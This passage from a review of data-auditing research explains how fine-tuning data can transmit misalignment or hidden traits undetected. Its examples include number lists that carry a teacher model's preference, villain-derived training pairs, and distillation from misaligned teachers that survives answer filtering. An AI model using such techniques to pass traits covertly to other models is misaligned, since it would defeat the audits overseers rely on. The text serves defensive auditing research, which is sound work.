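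The vector filter and projection difference don't have this limitation, because they can use the model as it was before fine-tuning. But they measure how much an example resembles a trait, and an example can have a large effect on the model for other reasons.

### Villainous text that does little harm

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this weakness in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active in misaligned models. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". This feature can cause misalignment. When the researchers artificially strengthened it in a well-behaved copy of the model, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

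The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated features like this. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. A language model wrote requests to match the suitable documents, and the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the 1,000 pairs that scored highest for quality and misalignment. In the run with the most misaligned answers, 4.6% were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

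When a language model instead wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, training on the results made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Training on requests and answers inspired by random documents made 4.0% misaligned. The villainous content therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only after the language model had turned it into the kind of answer an assistant would write.

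The researchers couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. The Stack Overflow experiment suggests the format mattered, since people wrote those answers and they still caused misalignment. Either way, a ranking by activations would have marked the web documents as dangerous, even though training on them did little except make the model incoherent.

### Forecasting from the content of the data

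An auditor could also have a language model read the dataset and predict what training on it would do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of this with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each forecasting question, the language model predicts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase one kind of bad behaviour. They found the correct answers by fine-tuning the models and then giving them multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless data caused in the same model.

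Leading language models did poorly at this when the researchers simply asked them for a probability, with AUROCs from 48% to 65%. Models that forecast the effects on themselves scored 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers did much better by splitting the problem into four numbers:

- how often this kind of bad behaviour had appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, according to a language model that searches the data and writes a report
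- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any of the 16 kinds of bad behaviour
- how often the model already behaved this way before fine-tuning

A simple statistical model, fitted to the results for 12 weaker models, turned these numbers into a probability. Its AUROC was 80% on five stronger models and datasets that weren't used to fit it. The prediction relied mostly on how strongly the data pushed towards bad behaviour of any kind, which fits the idea that a narrow flaw can have broad effects. The result is less certain than 426 test questions would suggest, because the questions came from only nine datasets.

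Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose examples to remove. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an ordinary fine-tuning dataset that had passed OpenAI's content filter. A language model read each conversation along with the forecast and removed those that seemed to show one of the predicted behaviours. On the multiple-choice questions, this filtering led to the least misalignment for three of four models and tied for the least on the fourth. But removing the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked as well.

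Fine-tuning on the filtered data increased bad behaviour by 0.09 points in longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.13 points for the full dataset. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that the forecasts describe whole datasets, while a filter has to choose individual examples. The researchers suggest using influence estimates to choose them.

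## What can an audit of the data miss?

Most of the methods so far rank examples, so they work only if the faulty ones stand out by their neighbours, labels, influence or content. But a dataset can change a model even when no example stands out. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait.

### Number lists that pass on a love of cats

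Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat". The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but patchy in open ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

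An auditor looking for suspicious content would find nothing to remove from these lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the data and put thousands of lists into a model's prompt, but no model could identify the animal. A search for label errors would not help either, because the lists have no labels.

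### A shift that no single list shows

The trait is in the statistics of the whole dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model puts 87 in 3% of its lists and the cat-loving teacher puts it in 3.3%. The teacher is only 1.1 times as likely as the original model to produce a list with an 87, which is no reason to delete such a list. But in 30,000 lists, the teacher would produce about 990 with an 87 instead of 900, a gap that chance would rarely cause. Deleting a random fifth of the lists would leave the share with an 87 at about 3.3%. Deleting every list with an 87 would remove this one shift, but a real teacher probably changes the probabilities of many numbers.

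An auditor could detect such a shift by comparing the lists with some from the original model, but a few extra 87s wouldn't show that it had anything to do with cats.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers are meaningfully linked to the animal. For example, a model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link that the model had learned from text, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concluded that accidental connections inside the model play a key role in the transfer. If so, reading the lists more carefully won't help. But they ran only one version of this test and say it doesn't prove that accidental connections are the main cause in an ordinary model.

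### What activations and gradients reveal before training

An auditor who has the student's starting model can run it on the data before any training. Hadley and Gultepe did this on data from two kinds of teacher. They gave one kind a written instruction to love an animal. They "steered" the other kind by adding a concept direction for the animal to its activations at one layer while it wrote.

They compared the starting model's average activations on 512 lists from a steered teacher with its average on 512 ordinary lists. The difference didn't correlate with the animal's direction. The vector filter also measures activations along a concept direction, so it would probably miss this trait. A map made from the same activations would probably miss it too, along with any cue the encoder doesn't represent.

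Gradients did better. The average gradient on a steered teacher's lists correlated clearly with the direction for the right animal in Gemma, and more weakly in Llama. This makes sense because adding that direction makes the teacher's lists more likely, and the gradient shows which changes to the activations would have that effect. For teachers with a written instruction, the gradients revealed nothing in either model. An instruction affects the activations at every layer, so a single direction at one layer may not capture its effect.

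Even the positive result depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers already had a direction for each animal, and they say they probably would not have identified the trait without one.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, reports that a single direction also explains most of the transfer from teachers with written instructions, whether the data consists of numbers, code or paraphrases. When Hadley and Gultepe tried to learn such a direction from the lists, it didn't reliably pass on the trait. Such a direction may still exist, but their average gradients didn't reveal it.

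### Turning a dataset back into an instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for an instruction that would explain the data. Suppose the teacher wrote the data under an instruction s*, and an auditor gives the original model some other instruction s. The model's average loss on the data is then

L(s) = H + KL(p(·|s*) ‖ p(·|s))

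H is the randomness in the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions under s are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. With enough data, the teacher's own instruction should therefore have the lowest loss, so an auditor can look for it without guessing the trait.

There are far too many possible instructions to try them all. The researchers' method, SALVE, narrows the search in three steps.

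1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction would go and trains them to make the data as likely as possible. The model itself doesn't change.
2. It asks the model to repeat its instruction in words.
3. It builds the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions with the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

On number lists from Qwen2.5, the loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction, and 0.437 on average with the instructions SALVE found. SALVE's instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that SALVE builds on did so in 7 of 20, and seven other search methods never did.

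SALVE also identified the animal in data that barely affected the student, including lists written by Llama models. A student that seems unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the data is clean. When the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the point where the student's preference began to rise.

SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, the search found but discarded wording that named the animal, possibly because more general wording fitted the data better. Gradients worked only for steered teachers. Each method seems to do best when it looks for the kind of change that gave the teacher its trait. An auditor usually won't know which kind that was, so trying both makes sense.

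Hu and colleagues also tested subsets of a real preference dataset that favoured sycophancy or misalignment, although the individual pairs looked unrelated to either. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three SALVE runs produced an instruction that revealed the trait. Runs on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. The instructions can include invented details, and one that hinted at sycophancy also included a remark about carbs. All of the test datasets were built to have a hidden effect. In a messier dataset, a single instruction may describe only the strongest effect.

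### Checking the student after training

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, compared checks before and after training. In one set of experiments, the teacher strongly favoured a single word, such as "seven". The student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, with "seven" left out. Its probability of producing the word still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in one model and 0.6 in another. The teacher also gave higher probabilities to related words such as "six" and "eight". The model's output layer represents these words much like "seven", so learning to favour them also raised the probability of "seven". Removing a word from the training targets therefore doesn't guarantee that the student won't favour it.

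The favoured word was easy to find once the student had been trained. Madl compared the student's probability for each token with the probabilities from students trained without a trait, then flagged the tokens with the most unusual increases. This separated students with a hidden preference from those without one with an AUROC of 99.9% for Pythia models and 99.6% for Qwen models. The favoured word was among the top five tokens for all 32 Pythia students and all 32 Qwen students.

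The comparison with other students matters because fine-tuning can change preferences even when the teacher has none. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports unexpected shifts in animal preferences after training on a neutral teacher's data. An auditor who compared a student only with its starting model could mistake such a shift for a hidden trait.

The same scan failed to identify sycophancy. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, then left words such as "yes" and "wrong" out of the student's training. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan detected a change, but no single token represented the behaviour, and removing the flagged tokens' effect from the output layer left the sycophancy intact.

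This data was more obviously related to sycophancy than number lists are, because the prompts still contained users' claims. The sycophancy was also easy to detect by testing for it, as Madl did by comparing how often the student agreed with false claims and with true ones. The checks that failed were those meant to work without knowing the trait. Direct questions would be less useful for a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Madl also transferred a harmless behaviour of this kind to students.

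Madl found no check that reliably predicts transfer in real language models before training. One candidate compares the direction of the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved as the teacher acquired the trait. It predicted transfer with an AUROC of 99.7% in a small image network. For word preferences, it scored 94% on a Pythia model but 49% on a Qwen model. Even with Pythia, using a separately trained version as the student lowered the score without reducing the transfer. In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, but this result shows that using a different model isn't always a safeguard.

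### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers. A setting called the rank controls how many there are. In Qwen2.5, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at higher and lower ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

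How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. In one test, a student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 20% under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT, and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. An auditor could miss the trait by testing the student under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

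Other results count against the idea that LoRA causes the effect. Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, without LoRA. Animal preferences transferred more strongly than with LoRA, even in Llama models that had shown little effect with it. In Madl's experiments, word preferences also transferred when training changed all of the student's weights, although those students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* covers five more LoRA settings, but these can't show whether LoRA is necessary. The original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't show this either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

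Nief and colleagues make a stronger case that the effect is fragile. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and Hu and colleagues found very little with the standard method. Yet Hadley and Gultepe raised the same model's preference for the chosen animal to almost 100% with rank-8 LoRA. They trained on three times as many lists, and other settings differed too. One trial run that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is harmless. Even if the effect required LoRA, it would still matter, because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA.

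### Why filtering the student's answers didn't help

A misaligned teacher can also influence a student without writing any of the training text. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on narrowly misaligned data, such as bad medical advice, then used them in on-policy distillation. In this method, a well-behaved student writes answers to ordinary requests, and the teacher only assigns a probability to each token that the student chose. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average of

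Σ (log p_student − log p_teacher)

A token adds to this sum if the student assigns it a higher probability than the teacher does, so training tends to make the student use such tokens less.

The researchers tested whether the student was simply learning from its own occasional bad answers. Before each training step, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers kept only those above 60 on both, which removed 15% to 20%. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training.

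| Student | Trained on all answers | Trained on filtered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Filtering changed the rate by less than one percentage point in every model. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher shifts the student's behaviour broadly instead of just reinforcing rare bad answers.

Even a good answer can contribute to this shift. Suppose the student advises someone with chest pain to see a doctor. The student gave the word "doctor" a probability of 40%, and the teacher gives it 20%. That word adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 to the sum, which pushes the student towards recommending doctors less often. The judge rates the advice as sound and keeps the answer. Removing the worst fifth of the answers leaves thousands of small pushes like this one. As with systematic label errors, the fault is in a pattern that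 many examples share.

Experiments that varied the teacher and the text separately support this explanation. They used a related method, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After a Llama student trained on a misaligned teacher's probabilities for correct reference answers to maths problems, 22% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 7% for the original model. When an aligned teacher supplied the probabilities for openly harmful answers, a misaligned Llama student's rate fell from 75% to 3%. An auditor who read only the text would have approved the maths answers and rejected the harmful ones.

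The text still affects how much misalignment transfers. With on-policy distillation, Llama's misalignment rate was 67% after training on a broad set of requests but 25% after training on maths problems, even though there were far more maths problems.

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student is trained only on the teacher's text, transferred less of the misalignment. After the same kind of filtering, Llama students gave misaligned answers 30% of the time, compared with 52% for their teachers. Some of the students' misalignment may come from mildly bad answers that scored just above the cut-off, but the number lists show that text can transfer a trait even when it contains no bad answers. An auditor therefore needs to know which model supplied the answers or probabilities, and to test that model as well as the data.
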